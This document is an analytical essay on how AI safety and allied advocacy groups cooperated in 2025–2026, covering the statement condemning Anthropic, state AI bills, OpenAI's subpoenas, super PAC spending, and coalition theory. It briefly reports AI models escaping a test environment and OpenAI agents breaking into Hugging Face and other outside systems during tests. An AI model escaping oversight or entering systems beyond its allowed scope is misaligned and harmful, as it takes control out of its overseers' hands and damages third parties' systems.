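The Future of Life Institute's announcement, *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), quotes the signers as saying that "we must curb Anthropic's political influence", but the published statement does not contain those words. They may come from an earlier draft. If so, the organizers removed the statement's closest thing to a practical demand, perhaps to make it easier to sign.

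FLI's leaders used much harsher language than the statement. Tegmark called Anthropic "the most guilty of all the AI companies" and told investors to consider whether the returns were worth risking the lives of their loved ones. *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (Combs, 2026) attributed that phrase to the petitioners as a group in its headline. This associated signers with Tegmark's words, though they had agreed only to the statement's three sentences.

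### How good is the case against Anthropic?

The charge about recursive self-improvement is the best supported, because much of the evidence comes from Anthropic. FLI quotes Amodei writing in September 2026 that self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". In the filing for its share sale, Anthropic disclosed that its model, Claude, was writing over 90 percent of the company's code, and warned that AI might "imminently" accelerate progress enough to meet its safety policy's definition of dramatic acceleration. FLI's older evidence, a leaked 2023 investor presentation that mentioned an algorithm for "AI self-teaching", is weaker because the phrase could describe many ordinary training methods.

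Anthropic weakened its pledges in February 2026, when it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally if its models became too dangerous. *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security*, published soon afterwards by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), discussed the argument that a company holding back alone would fall behind. CAIS saw a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development gives companies a reason to loosen their commitments further. It is hard to call Anthropic's change quiet, since CNN covered it and CAIS criticized it publicly within weeks.

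The lobbying charge is partly right. FLI points out that Anthropic would not back SB 1047 until legislators removed key provisions, and the company never fully endorsed even the weakened bill. But Anthropic also opposed the moratorium and was the first large AI company to endorse SB 53.

Anthropic's draft of a federal bill, which leaked in October 2026, did further damage. Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI blogger who had followed the moratorium fight, described it as a version of the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. In Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he doubted that it was better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. ARI, Encode and their allies had asked the Senate in September to let states go further than federal law, so Anthropic's draft went the opposite way on this point.

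Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the company had only turned its existing proposals into legislative language for a few congressional offices. He said the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted, and that some ideas, such as Amodei's on slowing development, were too new. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that circulating a bill means circulating what you are asking for. This is a good reply because an opening offer tends to set the upper limit of a negotiation. It shows that Anthropic was willing to settle for less than many safety groups wanted, but it doesn't establish that its motive was selfish.

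### The case for Anthropic

Anthropic does not appear to have answered the statement directly. A spokesperson told Nolan for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026) that the company wanted to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful developer can succeed commercially. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that, on the day of the share sale, Amodei spoke of an "obsession with safety" built into the company from the start. Neither remark addresses the charge that Anthropic is accelerating what it warns about.

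The more detailed arguments on its side predate the statement. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), Scott Alexander rejected the theory that AI companies invent dangers to win favorable regulation or advertise their products. He noted that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. He also cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control.

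Alexander's evidence counts against the view, held by some signers, that the warnings are marketing. It does not rebut the criticism from Soares or Tegmark, who believe the warnings and therefore think Anthropic's conduct is worse.

Three weeks before the statement, Mowshowitz took a position between the two sides. He wrote that a company can be the best available and still be "insufficient to meet the moment". He thought competent management and a sincere concern for safety might be enough if Anthropic's methods could solve the technical problems, but that if the problems were much harder, the outlook was grim whichever company was ahead.

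Advocates were already divided on this question before the statement appeared. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described a debate over whether to persuade developers to stop advancing their models or to keep the most responsible developers in the lead. Someone who holds the second view would have little reason to attack Anthropic the day before it raised $81 billion, unless they thought another company was more responsible.

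Soares did not entirely dismiss the second view. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, written under his forum name, So8res (2026), he said he was unsure whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because you think you can do it more safely than your rivals. But he argued that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. He accused Amodei of falling short of that duty, for example by changing the subject when an interviewer asked whether he earnestly believed AI could kill everyone.

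The argument is also unusually personal. According to Nolan, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 because they thought OpenAI did not take safety seriously enough, and most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told her that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". On the day of the share sale, more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement. One was Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company in September over safety.

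### The employees' letter

Less than four months before the statement, Anthropic's co-founders had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. More than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies published it on 28 July 2026. OpenAI's chief scientist also signed, according to Fortune (2026), which noted that two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped from a test environment shortly before.

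The letter and the MisAnthropic Statement stem from a similar worry, and each has over 1,000 signatures. The letter asks the government to help develop the means of slowing down and blames no company, so an employee could sign it and keep working on the next model. The statement condemns one company for not already holding back and asks nothing of the government.

The two positions are closer than they sound. Aguirre wants Anthropic to immediately stop pursuing self-improvement and "push for binding legislation" that would make its competitors stop too. Amodei has also called for legislation to slow development, though he wants much less than a ban. They disagree most clearly about what Anthropic should do before such a law exists. Stopping alone may let its rivals overtake it, but carrying on adds to the pressure on them to hurry.

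### Which demands divide

Asking for less does not reliably bring more groups together. The Senate letter of September 2026 called for binding standards, mandatory audits and protection for state laws, all of which would be expensive for the companies, yet both ARI and the head of MIRI signed it. The MisAnthropic Statement requested no legislation, but its first signers came from only part of the field.

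| Text | What it asks for | The view a signer has to give up |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban until there is scientific consensus on safety and public support | That a careful developer should build superintelligence before a reckless one does |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Government support for tools to slow AI development | That nobody will ever need to slow down |
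| Senate letter, September 2026 | Binding federal standards, compulsory tests and a floor for state laws | That companies can set their own safety standards |
| MisAnthropic Statement, November 2026 | Rejection of Anthropic's attempt to gain power | That Anthropic is a safe company which deserves support |

Almost nobody in AI safety believes that companies should set their own standards indefinitely, so few people in the field had to change their minds to support the Senate letter. People who want a halt could see compulsory testing as a first step, and people who want development to continue could see it as the goal. The superintelligence statement and the MisAnthropic Statement were more divisive because they challenged the strategy of working with the leading companies, or at least the best of them. Groups whose plans depended on that strategy would have had to abandon it to sign.

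This pattern fits the texts better than any particular group's behavior, because few groups have explained why they did not sign. Encode may have disagreed with the attack on Anthropic, which had helped Encode pass SB 53, or it may not have had time to consider the text before publication.

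## Did a common threat bring the groups together?

AI safety organizations all consider advanced AI dangerous, but only some of their leaders signed the statement against Anthropic. That long-held belief also can't explain why groups cooperated in June 2025 rather than in some other month. To explain the timing, the threat has to be something that appears at a particular time, such as a bill, a lawsuit or an accident. If such a threat brings groups together, they should start cooperating soon after it appears, unlikely partners should join them, and the cooperation should fade once the threat has gone.

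### Threats in other movements

Van Dyke and Amos (2017) reviewed research on alliances between activist groups in *Social movement coalitions* and called political threats one of the most powerful incentives to form them. In one study they cover, *Crossing movement boundaries*, Van Dyke (2003) examined joint protests by American college students between 1930 and 1990. Hostile politicians, such as presidents and governors, helped provoke these alliances, and student organizations that worked on several issues also made them more likely.

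Holly McCammon and Karen Campbell studied women's suffrage groups and the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, which campaigned against alcohol. According to a review by Van Dyke and Amos, the two sides did not work together at first because they disagreed about the proper roles of men and women. They began to cooperate after the suffragists switched to arguing that women had special knowledge that would be valuable in politics. The review also lists this study among those in which threats encouraged cooperation, so a threat may have helped, but the groups still needed an argument both could accept.

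Michael Heaney and Fabio Rojas studied an American antiwar coalition that dissolved after the Democrats won the White House. Many Democrats stopped protesting because they had seen Republican leaders as the source of the problem. The wars continued, so the threat that had united the coalition was apparently a political opponent more than the fighting itself.

Van Dyke and Amos point out that opportunities can also bring groups together. If opportunities also count as support for the threat explanation, that explanation will fit almost any coalition, since a threat or an opportunity is nearly always present in politics. A fair test has to count the two separately.

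### What came first?

| Episode | What came before it | How quickly groups acted | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Rapid progress in AI, but no single event | No clear starting point | The signers formed no joint body |
| SB 1047, February 2024 | Discussions of AI risk in San Francisco | No clear starting point | Two of the three sponsors also sponsored SB 53 |
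| Moratorium, May to July 2025 | A clause in the House budget bill | Less than three weeks, and one day after the June compromise | More than 250 organizations opposed the next attempt |
| SB 53, July to September 2025 | Advice from the governor's experts | Three weeks | The law passed, and its sponsors kept working together |
| RAISE Act rewrite, December 2025 | Governor Hochul's proposal to replace the text | Three days | Supporters accepted a compromise a week later |
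| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | A draft that would freeze some state laws | Within the month | Responses diverged once the sponsors narrowed the bill |
| Senate letter, September 2026 | AI incidents, and a Senate draft overriding state laws | About two months after the first incidents, and a week after a dispute over the draft became public | A House sponsor agreed to let states go further |

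The moratorium fits the predictions best because it appeared suddenly, had a deadline, and endangered laws that very different organizations cared about. Civil rights groups wanted to keep state rules on facial recognition, child-safety groups wanted rules on chatbots, and AI safety groups wanted SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Its opponents included conservative family organizations and critics of the AI safety movement.

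These partners did not have to agree on why AI was a problem. Van Dyke and Amos describe Jeffrey Haydu's study of a similar alliance for clean food in the late 19th century. Western farmers blamed big business in the East, temperance campaigners thought impure food encouraged drinking, and a consumers' league said women had a duty to protect the household. Haydu concluded that their different reasons made the coalition broader. Van Dyke and Amos suggest that this works for loose alliances, while groups that meet regularly and plan together need to agree on more. Signing a letter against the moratorium requires only a loose alliance.

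SB 53 is the clearest exception to the threat explanation, because its sponsors were responding to an opportunity. Newsom's experts had recommended most of the bill's contents, which gave the sponsors a better chance of getting the governor's signature than they had in 2024. SB 1047 did not follow any particular threat either, and it was the first time AI safety groups and an outside partner took on the months of joint work a bill requires.

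The speed of the responses is also less impressive than it looks, because threats in this record mostly produced letters, petitions and phone calls. A small staff can write a letter in a day and collect signatures by email, but a bill takes months whatever its sponsors are reacting to. The sponsors did their most demanding joint work on SB 1047 and SB 53, where they were trying to gain something new.

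Fighting the moratorium together may have made it easier for the groups to unite behind SB 53. Encode, Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction organized the state legislators' appeal against the moratorium in June 2025, and all three signed the letter asking Newsom to approve SB 53 that September. But many child-safety groups had their own reasons to back SB 53, and some might have signed anyway.

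### Did cooperation fade?

If a common threat held the alliance together, the moratorium's defeat should have weakened it, as the election of a Democratic president weakened the antiwar coalition. Supporters of preemption tried again within five months, which left little time for this to happen, and by then at least some of the groups had worked together on SB 53. The alliance did survive a summer without an active preemption bill, which is weak evidence against the prediction.

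July 2026 is a better test of whether a common threat united the groups, because the threat was reduced but not removed. More than 130 groups had jointly rejected the June draft. After Representatives Obernolte and Trahan narrowed its preemption, Public Knowledge, Encode and ARI each responded differently.

The groups agreed more easily on the worse June draft than on the July bill, as the threat explanation predicts. But the July bill also offered more in some respects, including a power to suspend dangerous models, and the groups may have diverged because they valued that offer differently.

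### The subpoenas

OpenAI became a direct threat to some of the groups in 2025. Elon Musk was suing to stop the company from becoming a for-profit business, and OpenAI wanted to know whether he or other competitors were behind the nonprofits that criticized its plans. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that at least seven nonprofits received subpoenas, which are legal demands for evidence. They included Encode, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the Midas Project and the San Francisco Foundation, a local charity with no particular focus on AI.

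OpenAI demanded much more than evidence of a connection to Musk. It asked the Midas Project to name everyone who had funded it, with dates and amounts, and to hand over all its documents about OpenAI's governance and structure. The Midas Project had one employee and had raised less than $75,000 the year before. OpenAI also demanded everything Encode had about SB 53 or the bill's "potential impact on OpenAI". Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology reportedly received a similar demand about SB 1047.

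A sheriff's deputy served OpenAI's subpoena on Nathan Calvin of Encode at his home one evening in August. Encode replied that it would not turn over any documents because Musk did not fund it. Calvin told Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, that Encode had heard nothing more from OpenAI by 10 October. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, found a lawyer, consulted other recipients and avoided producing everything his subpoena requested. But no insurer would then sell the Midas Project legal cover, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk.

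OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, defended the subpoenas as a normal part of litigation. He pointed out that Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, which gave the company a reason to ask who was paying for it. The brief would justify a question about Musk, but it hardly explains why OpenAI needed Encode's correspondence about a state bill. Kwon also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only submitted "comments for harmonization with other standards", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

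The court had doubts about how much evidence OpenAI was seeking. In late August, a magistrate judge temporarily blocked the company from seeking more evidence about Musk's offer to buy it and any role Meta had played (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that the demands on the nonprofits would have a chilling effect and be expensive even to fight.

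Similar pressure has united activists elsewhere. Van Dyke and Amos cite studies in which government repression led South Korean democracy activists to form alliances, and in which employers' hostility helped unions gain allies and donations. The subpoenas had a smaller effect. Recipients shared advice, and the Tech Oversight Project, which had not reported receiving one, publicly criticized OpenAI. There is no sign of a joint legal defense or a new campaign.

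Calvin had also decided not to emphasize the subpoenas while SB 53 was under negotiation. He told Goldman that he did not want the story to become "Encode and OpenAI fighting" instead of the bill's merits. So Encode did not use the threat to recruit allies when it most needed them. The Midas Project signed Encode's letter to Newsom in September, a month after both groups were subpoenaed, but most of the signatories already supported the bill.

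The subpoenas could even have discouraged cooperation. Johnston said OpenAI had in effect asked for a list of every "partner organization" the Midas Project had spoken to about the company's restructuring. A group that receives such a demand may have to reveal its allies' private messages, which gives cautious organizations a reason to avoid working with it. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* still listed the subpoenas among nonprofit leaders' worries months after OpenAI completed its restructuring.

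### The campaign against Alex Bores

The industry's other main target was Alex Bores, a legislator who had written the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and other investors launched the super PAC Leading the Future in August 2025 with more than $100 million. (A super PAC may spend unlimited sums on elections, as long as it does not coordinate with the candidates.) *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) describes how Leading the Future kept attacking Bores even though it had accepted the weakened version of the act.

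Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, and super PACs that favor AI safety rules spent $19 million supporting him, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, who received 39 percent of the vote.

It is hard to credit Leading the Future with the result, because Lasher was already the favorite and a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million helping him, NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reported. The industry did not get a friendlier candidate either. Lasher had supported the RAISE Act, and he promised on election night that he would not take his cues from either of the "two big AI companies". The campaign may have been meant to frighten other politicians, but Governor Pritzker still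 signed Illinois's audit law two weeks later.

The attack prompted opponents to organize and spend money in response. Brad Carson, the president of ARI, also runs Public First, a political committee he and others created to oppose Leading the Future. Public First spent more than $6 million on Bores through a subsidiary. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and investor in Anthropic, pledged another $3.5 million and told Brown and colleagues that his decision "resulted directly" from threats to make examples of candidates who wanted regulation. This matches a finding in coalition research that supporters give more when they fear a loss.

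Adam Kovacevich heads the Chamber of Progress, a trade group that opposed both SB 1047 and the RAISE Act. He told Rogelberg that the industry formed the super PAC Leading the Future because Anthropic was trying to pass AI laws. He may be partly right. Each side was reacting to the other, so treating the super PAC as the original threat makes the safety groups look more defensive than they were.

A week before the vote, Bores said that everyone who supports AI safety, from teachers to progressive activists, had "united" behind him. But he was a candidate, and most of the documented support was money. Charities could not legally have backed his campaign. So although the race is good evidence that a threat can mobilize donors, it does little to show that the threat brought organizations together.

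The electoral response continued after the race. In October 2026, another super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, started campaigning against candidates of both parties who had the AI industry's support (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). On the same day, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reported on a letter in which Guardrails Action warned politicians of "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety rules. Some advocates of regulation were now threatening politicians, less than a year after complaining that industry money would intimidate legislators.

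### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The independent evaluator METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Other companies later disclosed that their models had entered outside systems during tests. If a common danger brings groups together, these incidents should have widened the coalition.

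Judging by the number of signatories, the incidents did not bring the groups together. More than 130 groups had signed Demand Progress's letter against the federal draft in June, before the incidents, but only 20 signed the September letter to the Senate. At least 15 of those 20 had taken part in earlier campaigns or publicly criticized the June draft. The other five, including Common Cause and the AI research group FAR.AI, may also have signed some of the letters with more signatories.

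The partner groups changed how they described the danger. Few of them had stressed catastrophe in 2025, but in the September letter, which ARI published, consumer and child-safety groups warned of possible existential risks. They pointed to models "escaping human oversight and even committing cybersecurity crimes" and complained that companies had not been fully open about similar incidents with unreleased models.

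Design It For Us, a youth group founded to make social media safer for young people, changed its case in a similar way. When it helped lead the letter on SB 53 in 2025, it compared AI to social media. In *Tell Congress*, a petition for a law before 2027, the group takes up the central concern of the AI safety movement. It cites "loss of control incidents, hacks, and bad actors" and wants regulators to be able to block dangerous models.

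The incidents help explain what the signatories were willing to say, but they were probably not the only reason for this change. The June letter opposed a bill that would override state laws, while the September letter proposed rules for the most advanced models, which naturally involves discussing catastrophe. The legislation best explains when the signatories wrote. They began by saying that they were writing because the Senate was working on a framework, and they wrote about two months after the first incidents but only a week after Senator Cantwell went public with her concerns about the Senate draft.

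The groups also did not agree on whom to blame for the danger they shared. When CAIS published the statement condemning Anthropic on 18 November 2026, nobody from Encode or ARI was among the first signers. The incidents may have made everyone more worried, but the groups still disagreed about whether one AI company deserved more trust than the others.

### Who joined, and who did not

Common threats explain when the groups cooperated better than they explain which ones took part. They partly explain who joined, because partner groups tended to do so when a bill threatened laws on the subjects they worked on, as Public Knowledge did in June 2026. PauseAI, MIRI and ControlAI had less to lose from the moratorium, since they wanted a halt or a ban that no state could impose on the whole industry.

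Other AI safety groups did not fit this pattern. The Secure AI Project and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund each sponsored the kind of bill the moratorium would have blocked, yet neither signed the main letters against the moratorium. Either group may have lobbied privately, but the size of the threat does not explain why Encode signed and these co-sponsors did not.

Catherine Corrigall-Brown and David Meyer found something similar when they studied Win Without War, a coalition against the American invasion of Iraq. Many organizations opposed the war, but the ones that joined the coalition had worked together before or had connections to five key activists, according to Van Dyke and Amos. In May 2025, the allies of Demand Progress and those of Encode and Common Sense Media likewise faced the same clause in a bill, but they sent Congress separate letters two days apart.

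## Did brokers bring the groups together?

Demand Progress and an alliance of child-safety groups sent Congress separate letters against the moratorium in May 2025, and Encode signed both. According to the broker explanation, organizations like Encode make alliances possible, because groups that rarely deal with each other need somebody with ties to both. If so, the same few organizations or people should appear in many campaigns and be involved before the cooperation starts. Groups without such ties should be more likely to stay out, even if they agree with the cause.

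### The union leader and the environmentalist

Obach interviewed dozens of activists in five US states for *Labor and the Environmental Movement*, a study of when unions and environmental groups work together. Obach calls people or organizations that bring two movements together "coalition brokers." They usually stand somewhere between the two movements, so they can talk to both and describe an issue in terms that matter to each.

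One of the cases is from Fulton County, in rural New York State. In the 1980s, Sandy Fonda's environmental group campaigned against pollution from leather tanneries there, and Bill Towne's textile workers' union sided with the tanneries because it feared for its members' jobs. Towne once slammed a door in Fonda's face. Both knew people in a statewide network of unions and environmental groups, who urged them to make peace and persuaded them to speak at the same workshop in 1989. A year later, both happened to join the board of the local community college, where they took the same side in a funding dispute. When the state proposed stricter water standards in the mid-1990s and the tanneries again warned of ruin, the union backed the environmentalists.

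The network brought the groups together, as brokers are supposed to do, but other circumstances also helped. No broker planned the appointments to the college board, and Towne had less reason to believe the tanneries' predictions of disaster because he had heard them make such predictions before.

Van Dyke and Amos write in their review of coalition research that the importance of such go-betweens "cannot be overstated". They cite Ferree and Roth's study of a strike by day care workers in Berlin. Feminist organizations never joined the strike, partly because nobody inside them made the case for it. But Van Dyke and Amos acknowledge that groups do form alliances with others they have no connection to.

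Obach expects cooperation to be common within a movement and harder between movements. AI safety organizations' ties to child-safety groups, unions and consumer groups should therefore matter more than their ties to each other.

### Who signed four letters

One way to look for brokers is to see which organizations sign repeatedly. The table covers the 20 organizations on the Senate letter that ARI published on 16 September 2026. It shows which of them had also signed three letters in 2025: Demand Progress's 25 June letter, the 30 June letter against the compromise between Senators Cruz and Blackburn, and the 24 September letter from Encode and its allies asking Governor Newsom to approve SB 53.

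| Organization | 25 June 2025 | 30 June 2025 | SB 53 letter | Total, including 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| Encode | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| Tech Oversight Project | Yes | Yes | As Tech Oversight California | 4 |
| ARI | Yes | Yes | No | 3 |
| Demand Progress | Yes | Yes | No | 3 |
| Economic Security Project Action | Yes | Yes | No | 3 |
| Design It For Us | No | Yes | Yes | 3 |
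| Public Citizen, Public Knowledge | Yes | No | No | 2 each |
| Consumer Reports, FLI, Institute for Family Studies, Issue One | No | Yes | No | 2 each |
| The other seven | No | No | No | 1 each |

The table counts an organization and its lobbying arm or state branch as one, so it lists Demand Progress Action's signature under Demand Progress. Economic Security California Action (2024) describes itself as an affiliate of Economic Security Project Action. Neither signed the SB 53 letter, although the California group sponsored the bill.

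The same names recur across the letters, as the broker explanation predicts. Of the 20 organizations, eight had signed on 25 June and 11 on 30 June. Six had signed on both dates, and 13 on at least one. Encode and Common Sense Media signed all four letters, as did the Tech Oversight Project, if its California branch counts.

But a frequent signer is not necessarily a broker. It may simply agree with a lot of letters. The Children's Advocacy Institute, part of the University of San Diego's law school, signed all three of the 2025 letters, and there is no sign that it recruited anyone. (It is not in the table because it did not sign in 2026.) Counting signatures would also miss an organization that recruited heavily for a campaign that never produced a letter.

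Twenty-four organizations appear on both the 25 June and 30 June lists, including the teachers' union AFT, Greenpeace USA and the Consumer Federation of America. By then, the progressive and child-safety alliances shared so many members that they would have stayed connected even if any one of those members had left. Some of the 24 may have signed the second letter because Encode or Demand Progress asked them to, but a list of signatories doesn't show who asked.

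### Legislators as go-betweens

The clearest account of someone bringing groups together is about Scott Wiener, SB 1047's author. Nathan Calvin, then at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in August 2024 that Wiener had first published an "intent bill", a rough outline of the law he wanted. Wiener then looked for organizations to help him fill it in, and contacted the Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, which became the bill's three sponsors.

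This partly explains the deal that Astral Codex Ten could not trace, though Calvin did not say who proposed combining the groups' wish lists or whether the three already knew each other.

Go-betweens also drew Wiener into the San Francisco discussions that led to the bill, according to Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener (2025) on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast on AI law. They were people he trusted, some at AI companies and some startup founders. Frazier raised the complaint that Wiener had then listened to only one side. Wiener replied that he had texted an outline of the bill to venture capitalists and senior people in technology, including some he expected to dislike it, and had heard very little back. He also sent a draft to several people before introducing the bill, and some who thought it looked reasonable later opposed it.

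Wiener therefore had contacts on both sides, but he built a coalition on only one. Each group that joined him wanted something the bill could provide. Most venture capitalists did not want anything it offered, even if they knew Wiener.

Alex Bores has a weaker claim to be a broker. His consultations on the RAISE Act put him in touch with AI companies but did not connect advocacy groups with each other. Encode and the Tech Oversight Project both supported the act, but they had worked together against the moratorium and had little need for Bores to introduce them.

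Legislators seem to have linked the states. Wiener said his office had worked with lawmakers in New York and elsewhere. After the AI incidents of summer 2026, he, Bores and Daniel Didech of Illinois jointly called on AI companies to agree to slow the development of more powerful models, with independent checks, until safety research caught up (the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*). These contacts may help explain why the three states' laws are so similar.

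### Encode and Common Sense Media

Of the organizations, Encode comes closest to Obach's description of a broker. It helped lead letters against the moratorium, organize the state legislators' appeal and recruit actors to support SB 1047. It also worked directly with the other main alliance, which took more coordination than signing each other's letters. Demand Progress reported after the Senate vote that it had launched a campaign with Encode and the Tech Oversight Project to track how senators voted and mobilize their constituents.

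Encode was well placed to bring groups together because it works on more than catastrophic risk. The staff biographies on its website mention AI companions for children, the use of AI in nuclear weapons, and the Take It Down Act, a federal law against publishing intimate images, including deepfakes, without the subject's consent. Encode could therefore approach a child-safety group about a subject they both worked on. Obach calls such subjects "bridge issues". *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress* mentions that Brandon Guffey, the South Carolina Republican who was one of the two lead signatories of the legislators' appeal, had also campaigned for the Take It Down Act. That may be how one of the organizers knew him.

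Encode also employs Jesse Rothman to manage state and federal coalitions. Few organizations of its size would assign somebody to this, so Encode evidently considers it a large part of its work.

Common Sense Media's role is harder to assess because it nearly always appears next to Encode. Both groups led the same three letters against the moratorium, along with the Young People's Alliance. Common Sense Media was probably better known among parents' groups, while Encode had closer ties to AI safety organizations, so each may have supplied contacts that the other lacked. But none of the lead groups seems to have said publicly who recruited which signatories. If Common Sense Media brought in most of the child-safety groups, Encode had to win over only one large partner and did less brokering than the length of the signatory lists suggests.

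### The other candidates

Demand Progress has gathered the most signatures, from its letters against the moratorium to its *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026). It mainly organized progressive groups, many of which already worked together on other subjects. Its moratorium letters gave Encode and ARI access to a very large audience, but the rest of the AI safety field did not join them.

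ARI has the widest political range of the possible brokers. In October 2024, ARI and ITI, a technology trade group, led more than 60 companies, universities and nonprofits in asking Congress to establish the US AI Safety Institute in law, according to Longterm Wiki. The next summer, ARI helped organize child-safety groups and Republican state lawmakers against the moratorium. It also publicized a similar appeal from legislators during the dispute over the defense bill (MacKenzie, *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*).

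It is unclear what part ARI played in the coalition letters it has posted since. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published one in February that compared preemption to Section 230, the law that protects internet platforms from many lawsuits. It also published the letter of 16 September, but nobody appears to have said publicly who drafted that letter or invited the signatories. The September letter lists its signatories alphabetically, whereas the letter of 30 June 2025 put its four leaders at the top. ARI is the most likely organizer, but the fact that it posted the letter doesn't prove that it wrote it.

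Economic Security Project and its California affiliate have been the most durable partners from outside AI safety. The affiliate sponsored both California bills, and the national group signed three of the four letters in the table. They gave the safety groups a link to progressive economic organizations, but there is no evidence that they used that link to recruit any of them. Most of the economic and labor groups that opposed the moratorium joined through Demand Progress.

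### People who changed employers

Several people changed jobs between organizations and brought their contacts with them. Calvin led the Action Fund's collaboration with Encode on SB 1047 before moving there, according to his Encode biography. Brian McGrail also moved from the Action Fund to Encode. Nick Beckstead, who founded the Secure AI Project after working at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), had earlier worked for two large funders, according to his page *About Me*.

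Seve Christian was the lead legislative staffer for SB 53 and now directs Encode's California policy. Encode thus employs both a lobbyist who worked on SB 1047 and a former legislative staffer who worked on its successor.

These moves probably made later cooperation easier, but they don't explain how it began. Calvin worked with Encode before he joined it, so the alliance may have led to the job rather than the reverse. Christian worked on SB 53 in the legislature before taking the job at Encode, so the move cannot have helped create that coalition. Calvin, McGrail and Beckstead also moved between AI safety organizations, where Obach would expect cooperation to be fairly easy anyway. None of the moves explains why parents' groups or unions joined.

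### Cooperation without a known broker

Many opponents of the moratorium are not known to have been recruited by any of these candidates. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) quotes a consumer advocate who credited pressure from organizations as different as the Teamsters, the NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* lists a separate objection from each of the ten. Each group could oppose the same clause for its own reasons, so they did not need a broker to find a shared way of describing the problem.

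Much of this was parallel action rather than cooperation, though, as with the Republican governors' letter. Parallel opposition can defeat a bill if enough people object at once. It is less useful for writing a bill, because someone has to settle on a single text, as Wiener did for SB 1047.

In 2026, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an AI safety group, joined an alliance on workers that none of the candidate brokers led. The Economic Policy Institute led the effort with the AFL-CIO's technology institute and two other groups (*More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers*, 2026). FLI added its name after they had delivered their letter to Congress. It may have had a contact at one of the labor groups, or it may have read the letter and asked to sign.

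FLI had also recruited signers for CAIS's 2023 statement on extinction. The leaders of MIRI, PauseAI and ControlAI signed CAIS's later statement against Anthropic, though their groups had not signed the moratorium letters. Perhaps those three groups belong to a network that CAIS and FLI can reach but Encode cannot. But condemning Anthropic also suited their views much better than defending state disclosure laws, so they might have signed even if a different group had asked.

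### Ties that did not produce a signature

The Action Fund and the Secure AI Project are the hardest cases for the broker explanation. Both knew Encode well from the California bills, yet neither joined it in signing the main letters against the moratorium, while dozens of anti-trafficking and parents' groups with no obvious connection to AI policy did.

Encode may not have asked the two groups to sign. The letter was about children and musicians, so it did not particularly need two more AI safety organizations, and their names might have distracted from its message. If Encode did ask, the two groups turned down a partner they knew well, and ties matter less than studies of other movements suggest.

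The Action Fund and the Secure AI Project both signed the September 2026 letter to the Senate. They had known Encode in both years, so that connection cannot explain the change. The letter's subject is a better explanation, since it was about the safety of the most advanced models, an issue both groups had worked on from the start.

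## Did shared funders bring the groups together?

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, funded all three AI safety groups that sponsored California's bills (Encode, the CAIS Action Fund and the Secure AI Project) through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. If shared donors explain cooperation, groups with the same donors should work together more than groups with different donors, and they should start after the grants arrive.

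Donors could produce this pattern in three ways. They could ask for joint work, for example by paying for a shared campaign, and the terms of a grant may reveal this. They could choose like-minded groups, which would tend to agree about letters and bills anyway. In that case, a donor's grantees should have similar positions. Or groups could avoid allies and statements that they think a donor would dislike. This is much harder to observe, because a group that keeps quiet to protect its budget will rarely admit it.

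### Who gave what

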